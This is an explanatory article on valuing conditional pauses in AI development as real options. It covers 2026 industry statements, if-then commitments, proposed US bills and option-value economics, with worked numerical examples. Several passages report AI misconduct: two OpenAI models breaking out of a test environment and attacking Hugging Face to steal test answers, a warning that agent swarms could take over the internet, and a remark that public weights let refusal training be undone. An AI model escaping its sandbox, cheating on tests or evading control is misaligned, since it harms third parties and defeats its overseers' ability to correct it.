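# Valuing conditional future pauses in AI development as real options

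## What a conditional pause is and in what sense it is an option

A conditional pause is a halt to some part of artificial intelligence (AI) development that begins only if a stated condition is met, such as a test revealing a dangerous ability. Economists study this kind of choice with real options theory, a way to value the ability to delay a step or change course when some steps are irreversible. The theory is relevant to a current dispute about whether a plan to pause later can replace pausing now, and what must be true for such a plan to have any value.

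The word "option" entered that dispute in July 2026, when 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They worried that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control them. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace that process deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

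Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying that they do not want a pause but want to be able to have one at some point, with a third party's support. The signatories say they need a government's help to keep this option open, which people usually don't, because each company and each country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A right to stop is worth little if competition keeps everyone from using it, so the signatories were in effect asking Washington to help create an option that does not yet exist.

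### How a conditional pause differs from a ban or a slowdown

Under a conditional pause, AI development continues unless evidence specified in advance triggers a halt, whereas an immediate pause stops development because of evidence already available. In the debates of 2023, an immediate pause typically meant a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Supporters of a conditional pause wanted to set a risk threshold on standard tests, such as tests of whether a system can copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer whose system reached the threshold would stop until it could show that the system would not cause the harm in question.

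Proponents of a conditional pause argued that waiting would give safety researchers stronger models to study. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by the time the pause began, so it might win more support and last longer. People who disagree about how near the danger is can accept the same rule, because it restricts nothing that anyone is doing today. Proponents conceded that a threshold is harder to explain than a flat ban, that companies might game the tests, and that a dangerous model might be developed before the tests trigger a pause.

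A permanent ban has no such threshold. According to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). No later finding would lift the ban without a new law.

Slowing down, by contrast, involves no stop. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November Anthropic first specified a length of time. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable. This is a speed limit, because the wait starts regardless of test results. Parekh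 (2026), in *AI*, compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei would like the law to require, and adds that Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks.

Critics found this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, returns to his earlier comparison of the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, he argued, but Amodei's first essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50. After the 14-day figure, he revised the 50 to 85. The analogy also suggests a problem for conditional pauses, since developers who plan to stop when they reach a dangerous point have to be able to recognize it.

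The best-known detailed version of a conditional pause is the if-then commitment, a promise that if an AI model reaches a given capability, given safeguards must be in place or work stops. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model can do this may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

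The scheme leads to a pause only indirectly. A developer without the safeguards must not even possess such a model, so it probably has to stop development when the first warning signs appear, before it reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the duty applies once tests show that the capability is near. A company whose safeguards are ready in time never has to pause. This is part of the appeal to people who doubt the danger, because they can expect the commitment to require little of them beyond running the tests.

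### The parts of a real option

Suppose a firm owns a plot of land and a permit to build a chemical plant on it at any time before the end of next year. The plant will be profitable if demand for its product holds up, but the firm does not yet know whether it will. Once the plant is built, most of the money is a sunk cost, which the firm cannot recover because few buyers want a second-hand chemical plant. If the firm waits, it will learn more about demand before deciding whether to build.

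The permit gives the firm a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to take or postpone a real-world step. Option value is how much better off the firm is when it can postpone the choice than when it must decide now or never. While the firm waits, it loses sales and a competitor may build first, so waiting can be the wrong choice even when the right to wait is valuable.

The parts of an option carry over to AI, except that exercising the option is no longer the irreversible step. A firm exercises its option by building, which is irreversible, so it keeps its money while it is undecided. Whoever holds the right to pause AI exercises it by stopping, and the irreversible things happen when nobody does, because an undecided developer continues developing.

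The option's definition must also specify whether the holder puts off training a larger model, letting a finished model do AI research, or releasing it to customers, because halting one of these leaves the others running. The losses from exercising the option include forgone revenue, idle chips and staff, ground lost to rivals, and delays to any cures and savings the technology would have brought.

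Unlike the building permit, the right to pause has no fixed expiry date. It lapses when stopping would no longer prevent the harm, perhaps because someone has published or stolen the weights, or because a less careful rival has reached the same point, and the holder may not notice when this happens. Amodei gave a rough date for one danger, writing in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. These agents would be as badly aligned with human intentions as some that had already misbehaved, but more capable.

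An option also requires an investment before anyone can use it. The firm bought its land and applied for its permit. The equivalent for AI is building a way to check that other companies and countries have really stopped, which takes time. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, commented on the July statement that the tools have to exist before they are needed. The think tank IFP, in its reply to the statement, uses the economists' term and urges the US government to "create option value". It recommends using the government's existing AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare methods of verification. These steps would make a later pause easier to carry out without slowing development now.

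### Waiting, stopping and resuming

People who speak of "the option to pause" often conflate three rights: to wait before developing something, to stop after starting, and to resume after stopping.

A developer gives up the option to wait on a model by training it. The developer can delete the weights, but its staff still know how to make them. Under a conditional pause, developers give up this option for the models now in training and rely on the option to stop later. The option to stop has value only if signs of danger come before the harm and leave enough time to act.

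The option to resume gets the least attention, but it strongly affects the value of the other two. If a developer can restart easily, a false alarm delays it by a few weeks. If staff would leave, customers would switch, or no politician would dare to lift the pause, then stopping is close to irreversible, and a sensible holder of the option will want much stronger evidence before pausing. Two people who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about pausing because only one of them expects the pause to end.

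Two small examples of such a halt come from the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI wrote in a disclosure, which Nolan quotes, that it had since deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model of the two and restricted researchers' access to it. An encrypted model, unlike a deleted one, can be put back into use. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls, and then came back. Both halts applied to particular models, and neither company stopped developing new ones.

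### A right and a duty

An option to pause gives a developer the right to stop, while an if-then commitment requires it to stop if a warning sign appears and the safeguards are not in place. A developer that has only the option can also look at the circumstances and carry on without the safeguards. For a single decision maker who will judge well when the time comes, and whose promises influence nobody else, the option is never worth less than the commitment, because its holder can always do what the commitment would have required and can sometimes do better.

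An argument for binding oneself therefore has to reject one of those two assumptions. The first fails if the people in charge later will judge worse than the people in charge now, for example because a lot of money by then depends on continuing. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best today will not be the best thing to do when the time comes. The second fails if others act on the promise. A rival may agree to stop only if it is sure that you will, and an option to stop doesn't give it that assurance because you may not use it. Much of the debate about conditional pauses in AI is about whether these two assumptions hold, and an option value calculated without considering them will be misleading.

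As of late 2026, Anthropic has the right to pause but no duty to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He adds in a parenthesis that if the company no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He names no test or threshold there, and gives no outsider the power to hold the company to this statement. Anthropic once promised in writing to pause, but has since withdrawn that promise.

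On paper, OpenAI has a duty to pause. According to Nolan, it has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the level of risk that its own policy calls "critical", until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have met this condition, but as of 29 July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A company that alone decides whether its condition is met has much of the freedom it would have if pausing were a right rather than a duty.

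A developer can also still have a duty after it has lost the option. Suppose it makes Karnofsky's commitment, publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and learns a year later that the model passes the tripwire. The developer is still bound by its promise to store such a model securely, but it can't keep that promise because other people already have copies. Karnofsky notes that anyone with the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

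A legal rule can combine a right with a duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This duty would keep an option open without requiring its use. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so the government would have the right to order the use of an ability that the company must maintain.

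### Who could call a pause in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 the heads of the biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

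Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a determined group of agents would do without being asked. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

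A single company already has the right to stop. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but are held back by competition, profit and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their campaign as an attempt to capture the regulators. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation to work on safety. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can exercise the right briefly on its own, but not whether it could halt for a year while rivals kept training.

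Companies acting together could solve part of that problem, but competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for coordination on safety. The companies' only joint undertaking that autumn was instead an accord that six of them signed with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

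The US government has shown that it can hold models back. Besides restricting Anthropic's models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Members of Congress have proposed writing such powers into law, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. None had been enacted, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

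The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and uniform national standards among the original bill's provisions. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor or cosponsor of it.

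Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under a licensing requirement like this, a model stays unreleased by default if officials hesitate. But the requirement covers only release, so a company could keep training models and using them internally while it waited.

The SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, reaches further into development, though it is still a discussion draft. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into building frontier models, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft also contains an emergency power, which Jacobs described in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline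 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a means to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power is an option in the sense used here because its holder, the Commerce Secretary, could use it but would not have to.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress had passed it on the day Hashim and colleagues wrote, the limits on capability growth would have started in June 2028, after Amodei's 6 to 12 months run out in September 2027 at the latest. The emergency power would be available almost at once. Until the limits started, the government's right to pause would depend on one official's willingness to halt a model outright.

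## How to calculate the value of waiting

Suppose a developer has an AI project that is either safe or dangerous, but cannot yet tell which. A safe project would bring society a gain of 100, and a dangerous one a loss of 300, in arbitrary units. The developer thinks the project has a 0.8 chance of being safe, and wants the best result on average. These numbers are made up and are not estimates of real AI risk.

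The expected value of going ahead now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. The project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which leaves out the value of waiting, because this figure is positive.

But the developer could also wait for one period. Delay costs 5 percent of whatever the project is worth, and in the meantime there is a chance, q, that the truth about the project comes out. If it does, the developer goes ahead only with a safe project, and this prospect is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. If no news comes, the developer knows no more than before and goes ahead for an expected 20. Waiting is therefore worth

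0.95 × [80q + 20(1 − q)] = 19 + 57q

This is more than 20 when q exceeds 1/57, or about 1.8 percent. Such a small chance of news is enough because waiting without getting news loses only 1, while news might prevent a loss of 300. If one period's delay destroyed half the project's value, the chance of news would have to exceed one in three. If it destroyed three quarters, waiting would only break even even if news were certain.

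A third plan is to go ahead now under a conditional pause. If a warning always comes before the harm, the developer is certain to stop, and stopping then loses 20 in all, this plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. Waiting is also worth 76 if the news is certain to come (0.95 × 80). The plans tie because a one-in-five chance of losing 20 lowers the expected value by 4, as does a 5 percent loss on a prospect worth 80. A conditional pause can be as good as waiting, but only if the warning is perfect, stopping loses little and the developer does stop.

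### Four conditions for waiting to pay

Waiting can be worthwhile only if the decision maker is uncertain, news arrives in time, the decision maker is free to act on it, and the step is irreversible. In the example, waiting is a mistake if any of these conditions is missing.

A developer who already knew the project was safe would get 100 by going ahead now and 95 by waiting. One who knew it was dangerous would never go ahead, and so would gain nothing by waiting.

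If the developer is uncertain but no news can come, q is zero and waiting is worth 19, which is 1 less than going ahead. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about environmental decisions, where delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. News that comes after the developer has stopped waiting adds nothing to the value of waiting either. Anyone who argues for delaying AI therefore has to explain what people will know at the end of the delay that they don't know now.

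Irreversibility matters because a developer who could undo the project for free would have no reason to wait. It could start now and reverse course if bad news came. With the same chance q of news, starting now would be worth 20 + 60q, which is always more than the 19 + 57q from waiting. Even if stopping costs 20, starting now is worth 20 + 56q, which beats waiting unless the news is certain to arrive, when the two tie. Much of the case for a conditional pause amounts to a claim that AI development is not irreversible in this sense, because developers can stop cheaply before any harm is done.

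Finally, a developer may learn the truth but be unable to act on it. If a contract or a competitor forces it to go ahead whatever the news, waiting is again worth only 19. A conditional pause that nobody will use is likewise worth 20, not 76. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that the right to postpone and new information each have value only if the decision maker has both.

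### Two kinds of option value

Economists first developed the theory for land and forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve a piece of land when the benefits are uncertain and development is permanent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. In the example, such a planner would compare 20 with 19 and go ahead no matter how likely news was.

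Henry called this the irreversibility effect. The general claim is that people who expect to learn more later should be less willing to take an irreversible step now.

Henry's planners overlook the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that arrives while an irreversible step is delayed. In the example, it is 57q, because waiting is worth 19 + 57q if news may come and 19 if it cannot. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that it is related to, but distinct from, the value of information in the whole decision. The quasi-option value is what news is worth to someone who has already chosen to wait, so it cannot be negative, even when waiting is the wrong choice.

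A critic of Arrow and Fisher confused these two things. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that the quasi-option value works like a tax on the irreversible step. A planner who ignores future news would make the right choice if going ahead carried a charge of 57q. When the chance of news is 1 percent, the charge is 0.57, which is less than the advantage of 1 that going ahead has before the charge, so the planner should still go ahead. Arrow and Fisher themselves had written that irreversibility was not a sufficient reason to reject an action.

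Work on business investment led to a different measure, the value of being able to choose when to make an irreversible investment. McDonald and Siegel (1982) calculated it in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986. Pindyck (1990) explained the idea in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there.

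At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now brings a net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the ability to wait is worth $86. By waiting, the firm loses the first year's sale but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory worth only $550. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost sale would matter more than the risk of a bad purchase.

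Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this approach in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They define option value as the value of the best plan when the decision maker may postpone, minus the value of the best plan when it must decide now or never. In the AI example, the best plan with the right to wait is worth 20 or 19 + 57q, whichever is larger, and the best plan without it is worth 20. The Dixit-Pindyck option value is therefore 57q − 1, or zero if that is negative.

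| Chance of news (q) | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | Go ahead now |
| 1% | 19.57 | 0.57 | 0 | Go ahead now |
| 10% | 24.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | Wait |
| 50% | 47.5 | 28.5 | 27.5 | Wait |
| 100% | 76 | 57 | 56 | Wait |

Someone who says that delaying AI "has option value" could mean either number, and the difference matters when the chance of news is small. At 1 percent, the quasi-option value is positive, but the developer should not wait. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a decision rule for each. Waiting is better if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. It is also better if the quasi-option value alone exceeds the 20 from going ahead, as it does when the chance of news is 50 percent. Otherwise, one must add the quasi-option value to the value of a delayed project without news, here 19, and compare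 the total with 20. Traeger finds the Dixit-Pindyck value simpler for making the decision, but the quasi-option method better for showing how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much value is lost by delaying.

### The dispute over whether they are the same

For some years economists disagreed about whether these were two measures or one. Fisher compared the two models in a 2000 paper and concluded that they were formally equivalent. If so, environmental economists could have used the many results on financial options without further proof.

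*The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate 2003, published in 2005) shows a flaw in the proof. It splits the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what the decision maker gains or loses by delaying when no news will come. In the AI example, the pure postponement value is 19 − 20 = −1. Whenever waiting is the better choice, this value equals the gap between the two option values.

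Fisher's claim holds in some cases. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) points out that the two values can coincide when the decision maker would hold back now even without expecting any news. In their view, Fisher tacitly assumed this situation, and Mensink and Requate left it out. If the chance of danger in the example were 25 percent instead of 20, going ahead would be worth nothing, now or later, and a fruitless delay would lose nothing. Both option values would then be 71.25q.

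*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded in 2005 that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry quasi-option value are equal only in special cases. In the paper's example, the widget factory from Dixit and Pindyck's book, with prices and costs double those in Pindyck's earlier version, the Dixit-Pindyck value is $173 and the quasi-option value is $227. The first is the gain from waiting to decide compared with building now, which is worth $600. The second is the gain compared with committing now to build next year regardless of the price, which is worth only $545.

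The dispute is therefore settled, and the result matters for AI. People who would reject a project today anyway can use either measure. But people who would go ahead if they had to decide now must subtract what they would lose by delaying before they claim that the option to wait is worth anything.

### How far the benefits must exceed the cost

In the example, information arrives only once. McDonald and Siegel instead let it arrive continuously and asked how good a project must look before a firm should stop waiting. One of their illustrations is a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The government can always build the canal later but can never restore the park, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

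In their model, V is the present value of a project's future benefits if the firm invests today, and I is the cost, which the firm cannot recover. The firm knows V today, but V keeps changing by random percentages. The rule is to invest only when V reaches a threshold V\*:

V\* = I × b/(b − 1)

The number b is greater than 1. In Pindyck's version of the model it is

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

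Here r is the yearly interest rate on a safe loan. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the finished project would produce, as a share of its value. The firm forgoes this income while it waits. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in V, which measures how uncertain the project's future value is. When V rises by 1 percent, the value of the right to invest rises by about b percent.

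Two requirements determine the threshold. While the firm waits, the right to invest is worth a × V^b, where a is a constant. At the threshold, this must equal V\* − I, the net gain from investing, because the firm gives up the right in exchange for that gain. The two values must also change at the same rate as V changes, or the firm could do better by investing a little earlier or later. This second requirement gives a × b × V\*^(b − 1) = 1. Combining it with the first gives b × (V\* − I) = V\*, which rearranges to the rule above.

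With an interest rate and a payout rate of 4 percent each, r − δ is zero, which simplifies the formula. At a volatility of 20 percent, b is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the project cost 100 and was worth 190, investing immediately would yield a profit of 90, but the firm should still wait. At a volatility of 40 percent, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost. With no volatility, the threshold equals the cost, as in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

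A higher cost of waiting lowers the threshold. If the payout rate is 8 percent and volatility is 20 percent, the threshold is only about 1.4 times the cost. It also falls if the opportunity may suddenly become worthless, for example because a competitor releases something better. In McDonald and Siegel's model, this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With a 10 percent chance per year of such a loss, the threshold of 2 falls to about 1.5. But some margin usually remains. McDonald and Siegel find that even when a project's value is likely to shrink by a quarter over the next year, it can be right to wait until benefits exceed the cost by as much as 20 percent.

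For AI, the formula supports requiring some margin more strongly than it supports any particular size of margin. McDonald and Siegel could show that their figures were reasonable by pointing to the stock market, whose returns have a yearly standard deviation of about 20 percent. Nobody has a comparable series for the social value of a new AI model. The formula also assumes that value changes in small steps that the firm can watch, but the important news about an AI system might come as a single test result or accident.

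The formula does not always favor holding AI back, because it applies equally to a pause that would be very hard to lift. In that case, V is the harm the pause prevents, and I is the value of the benefits it permanently gives up. By the same reasoning, a government should want V to exceed I by a good margin before it pauses development.

### When the prospect of learning favors going ahead

Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered choices that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development. Hanemann found that some of their conclusions need changing when a planner can choose any level in between. Many real choices allow intermediate levels, such as how large a model to train or how widely to release it, and the irreversibility effect can fail for them.

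Expecting to learn more later can make a government less cautious about pollution today. A government that will never learn how harmful a gas is may keep emissions low forever, in case the harm is severe. One that expects to find out in ten years can allow more emissions now and cut them sharply if the harm proves severe.

In 1980, Larry Epstein worked out a general condition for whether the prospect of better information favors caution. It depends on how much one more unit of development today would help or hurt later, given what people believe by then. Better information spreads out those later beliefs, leaving people either more worried or more reassured than they are today. If the extra unit looks worse on average across those later beliefs than it does under today's belief, the prospect of better information favors caution. If it looks better on average, that prospect favors doing more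 now. In some problems neither holds in every case, and the condition gives no answer.

Alistair Ulph and David Ulph applied Epstein's condition to global warming in 1997 and found that even a simple climate model does not satisfy it. They showed that the irreversibility effect always holds in a narrower case, in which a government that expected to learn nothing would still later wish it could take back some of its past emissions.

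In 2000 Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed that attitudes to risk also matter. One of their results concerns people whose dislike of risk stays the same in proportion to their wealth. If such people would accept a coin flip that either doubles or halves their wealth, the prospect of better science is a reason for them to pollute less today. If they would refuse it, the same prospect is a reason to pollute more, unless irreversibility itself deters them. Cautious people can choose to pollute more because they expect to handle the problem better once they know more, and so feel less need to leave a safety margin now.

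Despite these exceptions, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognized. It does fail, for example, when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

A low-cost conditional pause can reverse the effect even for an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose stopping the AI project costs 10 instead of 20, and the chance of news, q, is the same whether the developer waits or goes ahead. Going ahead is then worth 20 + 58q and waiting is worth 19 + 57q, so the advantage of going ahead, 1 + q, grows as news becomes more likely.

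A developer who expects to be able to pause later may even start a project it would otherwise have refused. If the chance of danger were 30 percent, the project would be worth 70 − 90 = −20, and a developer who expected no news would not start it. With a perfect warning and a stop that costs 10, going ahead at once is worth 67, slightly more than the 66.5 from waiting for certain news. If the warning or the stop then fails, the plan has made matters worse, because without it the developer would not have started.

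### When the bad outcome is extinction

Pindyck's firm can lose at most what it spends on the factory. If it builds at the wrong time, it still exists the next year and can apply what it learned to its next investment. Human extinction would leave nobody to make later decisions, about AI or anything else, so the loss includes every option that people would otherwise have had. Nobody could learn from the extinction itself, so only warnings that come before it have any value.

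Such a loss is hard to price. For ordinary projects, financial option pricing partly avoids this difficulty by using traded assets whose prices move with the project's value. Pindyck notes that where no such assets exist, the method can still give an answer for any chosen discount rate, but theory does not determine which rate is correct. No market can price extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on an asset that paid out when it happened.

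The probability is no easier to measure. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) observed that one can estimate a health risk from many past cases, but cannot do this for global climate change, because it is a unique event. Extinction caused by AI would also be a unique event, so the 0.2 in the example would have to come from argument and judgment, and informed people could disagree about it by a large factor.

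The calculation can rank the plans only if the loss is finite. If the loss were infinite, a 20 percent risk of it would count as no worse than a one-in-a-billion risk. Going ahead now would have an infinitely bad expected value, and so would waiting if there were even a tiny chance that a dangerous project would go ahead afterwards.

A large finite loss works better, and once it is large enough, its exact size does not affect the value of waiting. If the loss in the example is 400 or more, the developer gains nothing on average by going ahead without news, so it never does. Because it acts only on true news, it never suffers the loss, and waiting is worth 76q whether the loss is 400 or 400 million.

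But this holds only if the news is never wrong. Suppose a test passes every safe project but sometimes passes a dangerous one. Trusting the test makes sense only if the share of dangerous projects it passes is below 400 divided by the loss. For a loss of 1 million, which is 10,000 times the possible gain, the test must pass fewer than 4 of every 10,000 dangerous projects.

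## Whether waiting or developing teaches more about the danger

People can learn about a technology by waiting or by doing. Learning by waiting means gaining information that comes with time, whether or not anyone scales the technology up. For example, a developer might train nothing larger for six months while its researchers study what its existing models have already done. Learning by doing means gaining information that comes only from building or using more of the technology, as when a developer trains a larger model and finds that the model can break into other companies' computers.

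The previous section's invented project has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the truth about the danger was as likely to come out during development as during a wait. Suppose now that these two chances differ. Waiting is worth 19 + 57w, where w is the chance that the truth comes out during the wait. Going ahead under a conditional pause, with a stop that costs 20, is worth 20 + 56d, where d is the chance that the truth comes out during development and before any harm.

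If d is 50 percent, going ahead is worth 48, and waiting is better only if w is above about 51 percent. If the first sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself, d is zero, and waiting is better as soon as w exceeds 1.8 percent. When delaying and stopping both lose so little value, the case for delay depends almost entirely on whether we would learn more about the danger by waiting or by developing.

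### If news comes with time

In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), people learn about the danger only by waiting. Each of the economy's many sectors uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, or when.

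If a disaster comes, every sector that has switched to the new technology suffers damage and would be better off going back to the old one, but some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning. The damage is proportional to the quality of the new technology, because a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. As long as no disaster comes, people grow more confident that none will.

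A planner who wants the most output after subtracting damage should switch a sector to the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the sector's yearly gain from switching. Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and α is the advantage of the new one in this sector, so the sector produces Q_O before the switch and αQ_N after it.

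The right side is the expected loss per year. The planner currently believes with probability μ that there will be a disaster. If there is going to be one, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The product of the three is the yearly risk that a disaster strikes and traps the sector.

The bracketed term is the present value of what a trapped sector loses. The sector can no longer use the old technology, whose future output is worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O), where ρ is the discount rate and g_O is the old technology's yearly growth rate. It is also stuck with a new technology that does more damage, δ, than good, α. That net harm adds up to (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N), where g_N is the new technology's yearly growth rate.

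In an invented case, α is 1, Q_N is 1.2, Q_O is 1, δ is 2, λ is 0.1 and η is 0.5. The discount rate is 5 percent and the old technology grows at 1 percent. The yearly gain from switching is 0.2. If the new technology grows at 3 percent, the bracket is 25 + 60 = 85 and the right side is 4.25μ, so the sector should switch only if the belief in a disaster is below 4.7 percent. At 4 percent growth, the bracket is 25 + 120 = 145 and the right side is 7.25μ, so the belief must be below 2.8 percent.

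A faster-growing technology is more valuable, yet it has to pass a stricter test, for two reasons. First, the damage to a trapped sector grows along with the technology, and in this case the extra point of growth doubles the present value of that damage. Second, more of the technology's value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total.

Faster growth also makes switching more attractive, because the new technology soon pulls further ahead of the old one. In the invented case, however, faster growth still delays the switch. If the belief in a disaster starts at 20 percent and falls as years pass without one, the sector should switch after about 9 years if growth is 3 percent and after nearly 12 if it is 4 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that from some date on, faster growth always means less adoption. As the growth rate approaches the discount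 rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration gives very long delays. They set the initial belief at 20 percent, the average wait for a disaster at 20 years and the chance of being trapped at one half, with damage of one to five times a sector's output. The economy should then take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) call it paradoxical that faster growth should slow adoption, and say that this result requires damages that are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

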